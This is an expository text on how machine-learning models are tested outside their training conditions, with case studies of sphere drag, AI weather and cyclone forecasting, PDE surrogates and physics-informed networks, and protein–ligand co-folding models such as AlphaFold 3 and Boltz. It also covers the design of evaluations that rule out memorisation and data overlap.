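The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere is approximately 24/Re + 4/Re^(1/3) for Reynolds numbers (Re) up to about 1000. At Re = 0.01, this formula differs from Stokes's law, 24/Re, by only 0.8 percent, so measurements with an error of 1 percent can't distinguish the two. At Re = 1000, the longer formula gives 0.42, which is close to the true value, while Stokes's law gives 0.024. A learner that had only the measurements at Re = 0.01 and preferred the simpler formula would therefore choose the wrong one for Re = 1000.

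A solver that has the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid, doesn't need measurements from fast flow. In *Solitary wave structure of transitional flow in the wake of a sphere*, Niu, Dou and colleagues (2026) simulated the flow at a Reynolds number of 1000 and obtained a drag coefficient of 0.52 on a coarse grid, 0.47 on a medium one and 0.48 on a fine one. Their method approximates the smallest eddies instead of calculating them. The computation is hard to avoid because, as Feng notes, exact formulas exist only for very low Reynolds numbers.

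The drag coefficient stays roughly constant between Re = 1000 and Re = 100,000. Near Re = 500,000, it drops to about 20 percent of that value, as *The Partially Saturated Cells Method for Complex Moving Geometries in Turbulent Flow* (2026) describes, a change physicists call the drag crisis. A learner with data from the whole constant range might expect the coefficient to stay the same at higher speeds.

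Human experts also had trouble with the drag of spheres. Rott (1990), in *Note on the History of the Reynolds Number*, recounts that around 1912 the physicist Ludwig Prandtl disagreed about it with Gustave Eiffel, who ran drop experiments from his tower. Prandtl resolved the dispute in 1914 by showing that the thin layer of fluid next to the sphere can turn turbulent at a critical Reynolds number. Physicists had known the equations of viscous flow for more than 60 years by then, but they couldn't solve them for this case.

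### Rescaling can bring a case back inside

The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere in steady flow depends only on the Reynolds number, as long as the speed is far below that of sound. A test case that looks like extrapolation can therefore be interpolation. Water has a kinematic viscosity of about one millionth of a square metre per second, so the engineers' towing tests covered Reynolds numbers from 10 to 1000. A round balloon one metre wide, drifting through still air at one centimetre per second, is 100 times wider than their largest ball and in a different fluid. But its Reynolds number is about 670, which is within the range they tested, so their data contain its drag coefficient.

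Rescaling can also reveal that an apparent interpolation is an extrapolation. A ball 5.5 millimetres wide moving at 0.55 metres per second is halfway between two of the engineers' cases, the small ball at 1 metre per second and the large ball at 0.1. It is therefore inside the convex hull on the chart of size against speed, but its Reynolds number is about 3,000, three times the highest in the training data.

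Rescaling doesn't help the learner that has seen only slow flow, because a Reynolds number of 1000 is still far outside its data. Rescaling also requires knowing which combination of variables to use, so an evaluator who supplies the Reynolds number has done part of the physics. There is better evidence that a model has learned something general when it finds that combination unaided from raw measurements.

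### What a failure or a pass shows

When a model has only data from another regime, failure is weak evidence about its ability to reason. The learner that predicted 0.024 had no information pointing to 0.46. An evaluator can infer only that the learner's assumptions don't suit fast flow.

Failure is more informative if the model had the equations and enough computing power to solve them. The evaluator can check that the task was feasible by giving the same equations and computing budget to an ordinary simulation program. If the program gets 0.47 and the model answers 0.024, the model has either ignored the law it was given or misapplied it.

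Passing a test shows that the model's assumptions suited that test, but those assumptions may not be the governing law. The standard network did well on tanh because of the same tendency that made it fail on the sine wave. A language model may have memorized the drag coefficient at Re = 1000, since NASA publishes a graph of it. As with the falling block, testing several regimes can expose a shortcut. A model that always answers 0.46 will be about right at Re = 1000 and 100,000, but badly wrong at 500,000.

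To support either conclusion, the design of a held-out regime should specify:

1. Which definition of "outside" applies, in which variables, and what share of test cases meet it. In *TabularMath* (2026), evaluators held out the cases with the largest answers, and found that this shifted the inputs only mildly.
2. What changes between training and testing. *OrthoReg* (2026) has separate tests for later times, new starting conditions and new values of a system's parameters.
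3. How far the test goes, and in which direction. For a substance spreading by diffusion, later times are easier to predict because the pattern smooths out, while earlier times contain finer detail, as *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) explains.
4. What the model receives, including equations, rescaled variables, software and computing time, and whether these are enough to determine the answer.
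5. What the model may have seen before, including published graphs and tables of the answers.
6. Where the correct answers come from and how accurate they are. An exact solution is best. Feng finds that modern drag formulas differ from one another by a few percent, so a finer scoring scale would be meaningless.
7. Which simple methods the model has to beat, such as a constant guess or a fitted curve, and how a solver that uses the law performs.
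8. Who holds the test answers, and how many times the evaluators train and test the model. Kutz and colleagues recommend an independent referee, because developers who score themselves can retrain until they get a good result.

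## Weather and fluid-flow models tested in conditions they never saw

Two kinds of computer model now forecast the weather. A physics-based model solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid that covers the globe. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and usually contains none of these equations. Researchers know which weather went into training, so they can delete one type of weather from the data, retrain the model and test it on what they removed.

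Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, which estimates conditions that were not measured.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, to test whether a model can learn from weak tropical cyclones how strong ones behave. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. They deleted from the 1979–2015 training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly the storms of Category 3 to 5 (the top three levels of the hurricane scale) and a quarter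 of the data.

A model might do worse just because it has less data, so the researchers trained another version on data that kept all the strong storms but had the same amount removed at random. A third version lacked strong storms only from the western Pacific, a fourth lacked them only from the North Atlantic, and a fifth had the complete data. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

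The complete and randomly thinned versions forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version without strong storms forecast central pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a day in 2023, but all of this version's forecasts showed a much weaker hurricane, with pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for five days.

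The randomly thinned version did well, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. The usual global weather scores didn't reveal the failure because they were about the same for all three versions.

Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean helped the model forecast those in another, where the physics is similar. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast that all 13 western Pacific test storms would intensify, and for three of them it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics didn't help, although the training data still contained plenty of them. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from rising moist air, whereas storms at higher latitudes grow out of temperature contrasts, so the same low pressure comes with different winds.

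The researchers also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Away from the ground, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. In words, the inward push of the pressure balances the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's spin. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Forecasts from the complete version broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and so did forecasts from the version without strong storms. FourCastNet could therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without respecting one of the main laws that govern them, as long as it had similar storms to learn from.

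This is strong evidence about FourCastNet because the researchers controlled its training data. They expect newer models that learn the same way to have the same weakness but did not test any.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Another test takes less effort because it uses existing models and checks their forecasts when unprecedented weather occurs. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for that place and calendar month. This is the range definition of extrapolation, applied to one variable at a time. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting neighbouring grid points separately.

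The study compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, with three AI models from 2023: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models were mostly more accurate for ordinary weather. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast was made). The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. This tendency was much weaker in HRES.

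Part of the gap may come from what the AI models train to predict. If the record is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, a model that minimises its average squared error should forecast 39°C, the midpoint. It will then miss every record of this kind, even if it has learned that the chance of one is 50 percent. HRES calculates a single possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

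Scoring only the days when a record occurred favours the bolder forecast, because it ignores false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, measured both kinds of error for 2022. Their figures for heat records are:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
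| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES still did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only records that actually occurred. With a score that also counts false alarms, it did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Once the researchers corrected for how readily each model forecasts extremes, the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about them. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier comparison, co-wrote this study. The earlier team had anticipated the problem and also compared cases in which both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record. HRES still did better in those cases.

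Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent, so much of this gap reflects forecasts that were too cool or too narrowly spread. On a fuller score for predicting whether a record would occur, WeatherNext 2 still did better than the corrected ensemble.

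The ranking also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis for their main results, but only 51 percent of the heat records in ERA5 are also records in that analysis. When they scored against ERA5 instead, the AI models no longer led consistently, though they led again in a comparison with 5,778 weather stations. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but that this doesn't currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble.

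A local record is a weak test of extrapolation because a model trained on the whole globe may have seen similar conditions elsewhere. A temperature that breaks London's record, for example, is ordinary in Baghdad. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and that this may be because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. The withheld-cyclone experiment is better evidence because it removed comparable storms from the entire tropics.

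### Successful hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

AI models have become some of the best tools for forecasting hurricanes. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's cyclone model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica. The company and the center are still working together in 2026. The model now produces 1,000 possible forecasts for each cyclone, up from 50 a year earlier.

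These successes are compatible with FourCastNet's failure, because the training data for DeepMind's cyclone model included very strong storms, though not Melissa. DeepMind trained the model on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 historical storms. Including strong storms is sensible for forecasting, but it means that good forecasts of Melissa can't show whether the model could have predicted such a storm after training only on weaker ones.

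Predicting a storm's track is also a different task from predicting its strength. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. Even the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the version trained on the complete data. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, which beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall between 2020 and 2024, did not beat them on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction.

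Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar split between position and strength in newer models. DeepMind's general weather model forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds in the first days of a forecast, when the ensemble came closer. ECMWF's own AI model has the same problem, and ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a prototype that strengthens the forecast storms. Still, the newer models seem to have learned more physics than FourCastNet. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for the weak winds, the models reproduced how high winds and low pressure occur together.

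### Surrogates for partial differential equations

Weather is one of many systems in which a quantity varies with both place and time. The governing laws of such systems are usually partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change in several variables. For heat flowing along a thin rod, the equation is

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature, t is time, x is the position along the rod and α is the diffusivity, which measures how readily heat spreads. In words, a point warms up if it is colder than the average of its neighbours, and cools down if it is hotter.

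Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, contrast models that solve equations derived from physical laws with surrogates trained on examples of inputs and outputs. They recommend that developers of surrogates state the conditions under which they trained and tested the model, and those in which people will use it. A glacier model trained only on recent measurements, for instance, may fail under a future climate.

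Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, tested surrogates on new starting conditions while keeping each equation and its parameters the same. The systems included spreading heat, swirling fluid and reacting chemicals, and they trained surrogates on at most 100 simulations of each. A surrogate received seven successive snapshots and predicted the next change. The researchers fed each prediction back in for about 100 steps. The test simulations started from different shapes, such as a few lines instead of randomly scattered blobs.

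The best surrogate continued the new patterns qualitatively correctly and kept quantities such as mass and energy closer to their true values than the other surrogates did. It was a fairly simple network that computes each point from nearby points. This design gives it an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to adopt one kind of rule when limited data allow many. The bias suits the heat equation, in which what happens at a point also depends only on its immediate surroundings. Most small patches of a new starting shape may therefore look familiar even if the whole shape does not, which makes this a fairly mild test of extrapolation.

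New parameters can be harder for a surrogate model to handle. Suppose a surrogate has learned that a ripple of heat keeps 90 percent of its height after each step. If the diffusivity doubles, the ripple should keep only 81 percent. After ten steps, the true ripple has 12 percent of its original height, but a surrogate that applies the old rule predicts 35 percent. To predict the faster decay, the surrogate would have to receive the new diffusivity as an input or infer it from the snapshots, and it would have to have learned how diffusivity affects the decay.

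How well a surrogate predicts times beyond its training simulations depends on the system. Heat diffusion smooths out small errors, so a surrogate can often stay accurate for longer. In turbulent flow, small errors grow, and the surrogate carries them forward because each prediction is the input to the next. The runs in Nguyen and Sandfeld's tests were about as long as the training simulations, so they don't show how accurate the predictions would be much later.

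### Putting the equation into the training objective

Developers who know the governing law can use it in training. The result is called a physics-informed neural network. For the heated rod, it works as follows:

1. The network takes a position x and a time t, and returns a temperature N(x, t).
2. Software calculates how fast N changes with position and time. It can do this exactly because the network is itself a mathematical formula.
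3. The software puts these rates into the heat equation and computes R = ∂N/∂t − α ∂²N/∂x². If the network satisfies the equation at that point, R is zero.
4. The developers choose many points along the rod and in time, and average R² over them.
5. Training adjusts the network to minimise a total error:

   E = (data error) + λ₁ × (average of R²) + λ₂ × (error at the rod's ends and at the start)

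   The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

The equation thus acts as a penalty during training, and the finished network doesn't solve it again for each new question. If all the chosen points lie within the first ten seconds, E doesn't penalise a wrong answer at 20 seconds. The developers can add points at later times, but then they are using the equation to solve the problem there, and the network is no longer extrapolating.

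A small value of R doesn't guarantee an accurate answer either. A rod with the same temperature everywhere satisfies the heat equation perfectly, so only the other terms in E can rule out that answer when it is wrong. Badly chosen weights can make training settle on a poor compromise between the terms.

Errors also grow when a network works backwards in time. For a rod whose ends stay at fixed temperatures, the solution depends on time through the Fourier number αt/L², where L is the rod's length. As this number rises by 0.02, a ripple with five half-waves along the rod shrinks to 1/139 of its height. An error of 0.1 percent in that ripple therefore grows to 14 percent when the network works backwards over the same interval.

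*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* describes two networks trained on the middle part of a rod's heating, one physics-informed and one that learns from sequences. Both were accurate within that period, but their errors rose substantially when they predicted earlier times. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the networks and the physics. For example, the depth that heat reaches in the rod is proportional to the square root of time, but the sequence network received time itself as input.

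They then rescaled time, built the end temperatures into the physics-informed network and extended the predictions in small steps, which gave accurate results outside the original data. But they tuned the method by comparing its first steps outside the data with the exact solution, so only predictions beyond those steps can count as a held-out test.

### Hidden tests with a common referee

Kutz and colleagues recommend an independent referee as part of the common task framework, their proposal for science and engineering. Every team receives the same training data and instructions, and submits predictions for test data that only the referee holds. The referee, which they name as the non-profit Sage Bionetworks, scores the submissions and posts the results on a public scoreboard. Each team must share its code.

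The permanent collection has six systems, including a double pendulum, the Lorenz equations (a simple model of chaotic motion) and Burgers' equation (a simplified equation of fluid flow). For each system, a team gets ten training sets and must produce nine sets of predictions. The tasks cover forecasting, noisy measurements and limited data. Each method gets several scores because it may do well on one task and poorly on another. Even with a referee, a team that submits many times can learn from its scores.

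The framework hides the test data, but it doesn't hide the laws that generate the data. The Lorenz equations are in many textbooks, so a language model could recognise the system from the training data it is given, write down the equations and solve them numerically. Even an excellent forecast made this way would not show that the model could discover a law from data.

### What carries over to language models

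Surrogates are not trained on written physical laws, so FourCastNet had to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones using past weather alone. A language model's training data probably include the equations of fluid motion, the balance of forces in a cyclone and descriptions of many Category 5 storms. A language model's failure on a strong storm is therefore better evidence about its reasoning than FourCastNet's failure is, as long as the language model had the information and computing power to apply those laws.

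A pass is weaker evidence for a language model than for a surrogate, because the language model may have read the answer. A surrogate that succeeds in a regime researchers deleted from its training data can't be recalling an example from that regime. Researchers could in principle delete a topic from a language model's training data and train it again, but even the 25 small FourCastNet models took about a week each on four processors, and a large language model takes far more computation to train. Deleting a law from much of the web would also be difficult, because it appears in so many forms.

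A language model that can run code may not need to extrapolate, because it can write a program that solves the governing equation, as HRES does for weather. The test then measures whether the model chose the right equation and solved it correctly. Physics-informed networks are trained to satisfy an equation, but their answers can still violate it outside the training conditions. Similarly, a language model may be able to recite a law without applying it.

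Much of the experimental design does carry over to language models. A language model's average score can hide a failure on rare cases, as FourCastNet's global scores did. Evaluators also need a control like the randomly thinned version, such as a familiar question of equal length and difficulty, to check whether a model fails because the case is new or because the calculation is long. They should also search all the training data for similar cases, since training on strong storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast them in another.

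A test containing only questions for which the textbook formula is wrong would favor a model that rejects every textbook formula. Scoring weather models only on record-breaking days has a similar flaw: it favors a model that forecasts too many records, because its false alarms aren't counted. Evaluators can detect a model that habitually rejects textbook formulas by including questions for which the formula is right.

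## Molecular and materials models tested on unfamiliar structures

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, usually in a hollow on its surface called a binding pocket. Where the molecule settles depends on physical forces: opposite charges attract, like charges repel, oily groups avoid water, and atoms can't overlap. A program can calculate the molecule's position from these forces, or it can learn to predict it from thousands of past cases, as AI weather models do. Evaluators can test a program by altering the protein so that the familiar answer becomes physically impossible, which they can't do with weather.

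### How co-folding models work

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. A co-folding model takes the protein's amino acid sequence and a text description of a small molecule (the ligand), and predicts the positions of all their atoms together. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, explains that these models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured structures.

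AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and a sister company released in 2024, is the best-known example. It first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. A neural network then moves the atoms step by step from random positions towards a plausible structure. The model generates several structures this way and ranks them by its own estimate of their accuracy. Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 work in much the same way. The basic procedure does not calculate the forces between atoms.

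The older method, docking, does use approximate formulas for these forces. A docking program takes a known protein shape, tries the ligand in many positions and scores each one.

Evaluators compare the predicted pose, meaning the ligand's position, orientation and shape, with the measured one. They line up the two proteins, measure how far each of the ligand's N atoms is from its true position, and calculate the root-mean-square deviation:

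RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)/N]

A pose usually counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. If a model places 15 of a ligand's 20 atoms perfectly and the other five 4 ångströms away, the RMSD is exactly 2 ångströms.

### Sorting test cases by similarity

Developers usually test co-folding models on structures released after the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data. But a new structure may still be familiar, because laboratories often publish structures that are nearly identical to older ones. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that measures this similarity directly. It contains 2,600 complexes, each a protein with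 one or more ligands, released after the 30 September 2021 cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

Each ligand gets a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest complex in the training data. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, writes out the formula, which on this scale is

similarity = 100 × c × (F + 1 − P)/2

To calculate it, software lays the new ligand over an old one. F measures how well the two ligands' chemical features, such as rings and charged groups, line up. P is the fraction of the new ligand's volume that lies outside the old one. The last quantity, c, is the fraction of the amino acids around the new ligand that have counterparts around the old one.

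Suppose F is 0.8, P is 0.3 and c is 0.6. The two ligands match fairly well, at 0.75, but the pockets only partly match, so the similarity is 45. If an identical ligand had the same pose in an almost unrelated pocket, with c at 0.1, the similarity would be only 10.

About 75 percent of the ligands in Runs N' Poses score above 50, even though all of them came out after the cutoff. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark that developers often use, 87 percent of complexes score above 50. A high average on such a set may mostly reflect familiar cases.

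Škrinjar and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if its RMSD was below 2 ångströms and it reproduced the distances between ligand and protein atoms. All four models succeeded less often as similarity decreased. Walters describes the decline as almost linear and notes that below a similarity of 80, the models fall noticeably short of the 80 to 90 percent success that most co-folding studies report. Clinical Laboratory International reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 23.3 percent of cases in the hardest group, where similarity ranged from 0 to 20.

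To check whether unfamiliar complexes are harder to predict by any method, the researchers gave a docking program the correct protein shape and the location of the pocket. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are no harder for a physics-based method. This control serves the same purpose as the randomly thinned training data in the cyclone experiment. It isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because nobody has the correct protein shape until it has been determined by experiment.

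Another comparison used a method that copies the most similar training complex. It built the new protein on that template, laid the new ligand over the old one and adjusted it slightly to remove overlaps. For familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially when the researchers scored only the RMSD. They used the true structure to choose the template, which gave the copying method an advantage. Even so, the result shows that a model can succeed on familiar complexes with very little physics.

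The models usually found the right pocket. Even among complexes with similarities of only 30 to 40, the protein shared on average more than 60 percent of its sequence with its closest training case. The difficulty was more often an unfamiliar pose in a familiar pocket. The models were better at placing ligands that resemble common biological molecules, which appear in many different pockets in the training data. When the researchers removed these ligands, the decline became closer to linear.

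More data of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Boltz-2 has a training cutoff of June 2023 and trained on more than 25,000 additional entries from the archive. This made more of the test cases familiar, but Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1 on those that remained unfamiliar. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a similar result for short protein fragments. Boltz-2 led on a dataset that overlapped with its training data but fell slightly behind AlphaFold 3 on one that didn't.

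Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February that IsoDDE, its new drug design engine, more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the hardest group, and Clinical Laboratory International reports its success rate as 50 percent. AlphaFold 3's score is therefore not a limit on what AI can do. The announcement doesn't explain whether the gain came from more data, a different design or more computation, so it provides little evidence about whether IsoDDE relies more on physics.

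### Changing the binding site

Similarity binning can show that familiarity matters, but not how a model handles a new case. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* by altering a familiar complex and checking whether the prediction changed as physics requires. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place.

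The researchers replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways. Replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removes the side groups that bind ATP. Replacing them with phenylalanine fills the binding pocket with bulky, oily rings. The third version, which they call inversion, replaces each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. In other tests, they left the protein unchanged and replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one, two or three positively charged groups.

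They then ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often the ligand would stay bound:

| Change | Ligand bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All found the usual pose, with RMSDs from 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | All kept the usual pose, with small shifts |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept ATP fully inside; the others adapted somewhat |
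| Pocket inverted | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket, in nearly the same pose |
| ATP's tail made positive | 0% | Little change at first; with three positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models because the simulation also left ATP in place 42 percent of the time. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way in. The phenylalanine and inversion results are much stronger evidence because several of those predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

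In another test, the researchers added methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen, to a glucose molecule. These make it bulkier and less able to form the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its pocket. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the glucose out gradually, and Boltz-1 was slowest to respond. Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one methyl group and 6 percent with two, so Chai-1 seems to have expelled it too early.

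Because CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, the researchers repeated the three pocket changes on the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that none of the four models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted nearly the right pose for the inhibitor in the normal protein and kept that pose after every change. They can't have memorized that exact complex, but they may have relied on similar ligands in related pockets.

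A larger test of AlphaFold 3 alone applied the pocket changes to 285 complexes. Among its more confident predictions, 78 percent were correct for the unaltered proteins. After the changes, between 42 and 52 percent still showed the original pose. Altering the pocket therefore changed some predictions, but most of those that were originally correct stayed the same.

The input may be part of the explanation, because a search for relatives of the altered protein probably finds the same sequences as before, so the network receives mostly the same information. An evaluator could test this by making the same changes in all the related sequences. Nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answers depend on simulations and chemical judgment.

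Co-folding models also tend to place ligands in a protein's main pocket when they bind elsewhere. Walters repeated part of a study of 16 proteins that each have a main pocket and a second one. Boltz-1 placed most of the ligands for the second pocket more than 10 ångströms from their true positions, often in the main pocket. All these structures were public before 2021 and were probably in the training data, so recalling them would have given the right answers. The errors therefore look more like the effect of a common pattern, since most known ligands for these proteins bind in the main pocket.

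### New ligands for a familiar protein

A prospective test uses answers that become available only after the models' training has ended. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used unpublished structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, and judged 489 good enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70 percent of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their positions in those structures, compared with 53 percent for Boltz-2 and 40 percent for a docking program.

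These results rule out recall of the exact complexes from the archive, but the protein was familiar. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the cutoffs. All 551 new ones bind in the same active site, and most belong to four broad chemical families. The test therefore shows that the models can place new ligands in a well-studied pocket, a common task in drug development. It doesn't show how well they would do on a protein with no known ligands.

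Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful link between AlphaFold 3's errors and a ligand's similarity to the nearest one in the training data. This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but the two studies measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in their pockets and found that chemical comparisons miss some close matches. Ligands with quite different chemical structures can bind to the same parts of Mac1, so many of the new ligands might count as familiar if compared by how they sit in the pocket.

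Familiarity alone does not easily explain why Boltz-2 was the least accurate of the three models, since it has the latest training cutoff and could have trained on more Mac1 structures than the others.

Some ligands change the shape of the Mac1 pocket. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of the 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twists and none of the 20 in which a loop swings open, yet it placed the ligands accurately overall. In the published peer review, Kim and colleagues call this "somewhat unsettling" and suggest that the models may rely on contacts that recur across many ligands instead of modelling the physics of the whole complex.

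All the Mac1 ligands were also known to bind. On three other proteins, the researchers tested whether the models could separate real ligands from molecules that had looked promising but failed in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores did this less well than docking scores, but docking had an advantage because docking programs had selected the molecules.

Genesis Molecular AI (2026) tested a newer system, Pearl, on a similar set of 802 complexes of a viral enzyme and reports a 78 percent success rate. That rate counts the best of 25 attempts at each ligand, and a chemist couldn't tell which attempt was best without knowing the correct structure. The test set again covers a single protein.

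### Whether the network's design is to blame

Škrinjar and colleagues suspect that a shortage of data causes much of the memorisation, since drug-like molecules rarely appear in many different pockets. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) investigates whether the network's design is another cause.

A force field is a function that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and the slope of that energy gives the forces. For two electric charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r, the energy is

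E = kq₁q₂/r

where k is a constant. Halving the distance doubles the energy, so a network needs precise information about distances to learn even this simple law.

Boltz-1 uses attention, which controls how much information about one atom affects the network's description of another. A number called the pair bias adjusts this influence for each pair of atoms. When the researchers trained Boltz-1 to predict energies, it did worse than networks designed for that task. They traced the problem to the way Boltz-1 feeds distances into the pair bias. Simple changes, including a new pair bias, significantly improved how well it learned energies.

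This is good evidence that the original design makes one kind of physics harder to learn. It is weaker evidence about why co-folding models fail on unfamiliar ligands, because a network that predicts energies well won't necessarily find the right pose. Both the data and the design may contribute to these failures. A network that handles distances poorly would improve little with extra structures, which would fit Boltz-2's lack of progress.

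Boltz-2 has nevertheless learned some physics. Proteins move between shapes and spend more time in those with lower free energy. Hasyim measured how often Boltz-2 generates each shape, including very rare ones. For the protein EF-Tu, it produced a half-open shape between two known forms, although the training data contained no such structure. One standard force field has an energy minimum at exactly that shape, which suggests that Boltz-2 did more than recall the two known forms. A second force field has no minimum there, so the evidence is mixed.

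The frequencies were much less realistic than the shapes. Experiments find the small protein chignolin unfolded about 45 percent of the time, but Boltz-2 gave it only a 0.0025 percent chance of leaving its folded state. Co-folding models learn mostly from experimental structures of proteins held still in crystals, and Hasyim found that Boltz-2's predictions lean towards crystal-like states.

### Holding out whole groups of materials

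Researchers who predict the properties of materials, such as hardness or electrical conductivity, have the same trouble with near-duplicates. If they split a database at random, many test materials will have close relatives in the training set. Leave-one-cluster-out testing tries to prevent this:

1. Describe each material with numbers, such as the proportions of its elements and the spacing of its atoms.
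2. Use a clustering program to sort the materials into groups with similar descriptions.
3. Hide one group, train the model on the rest and test it on the hidden group.
4. Repeat until every group has been the hidden one, then compare the errors with those from a random split.

Evaluators can also form the groups by hand, for instance by holding out every compound that contains a certain element. Either way, a held-out group can still lie between groups in the training data.

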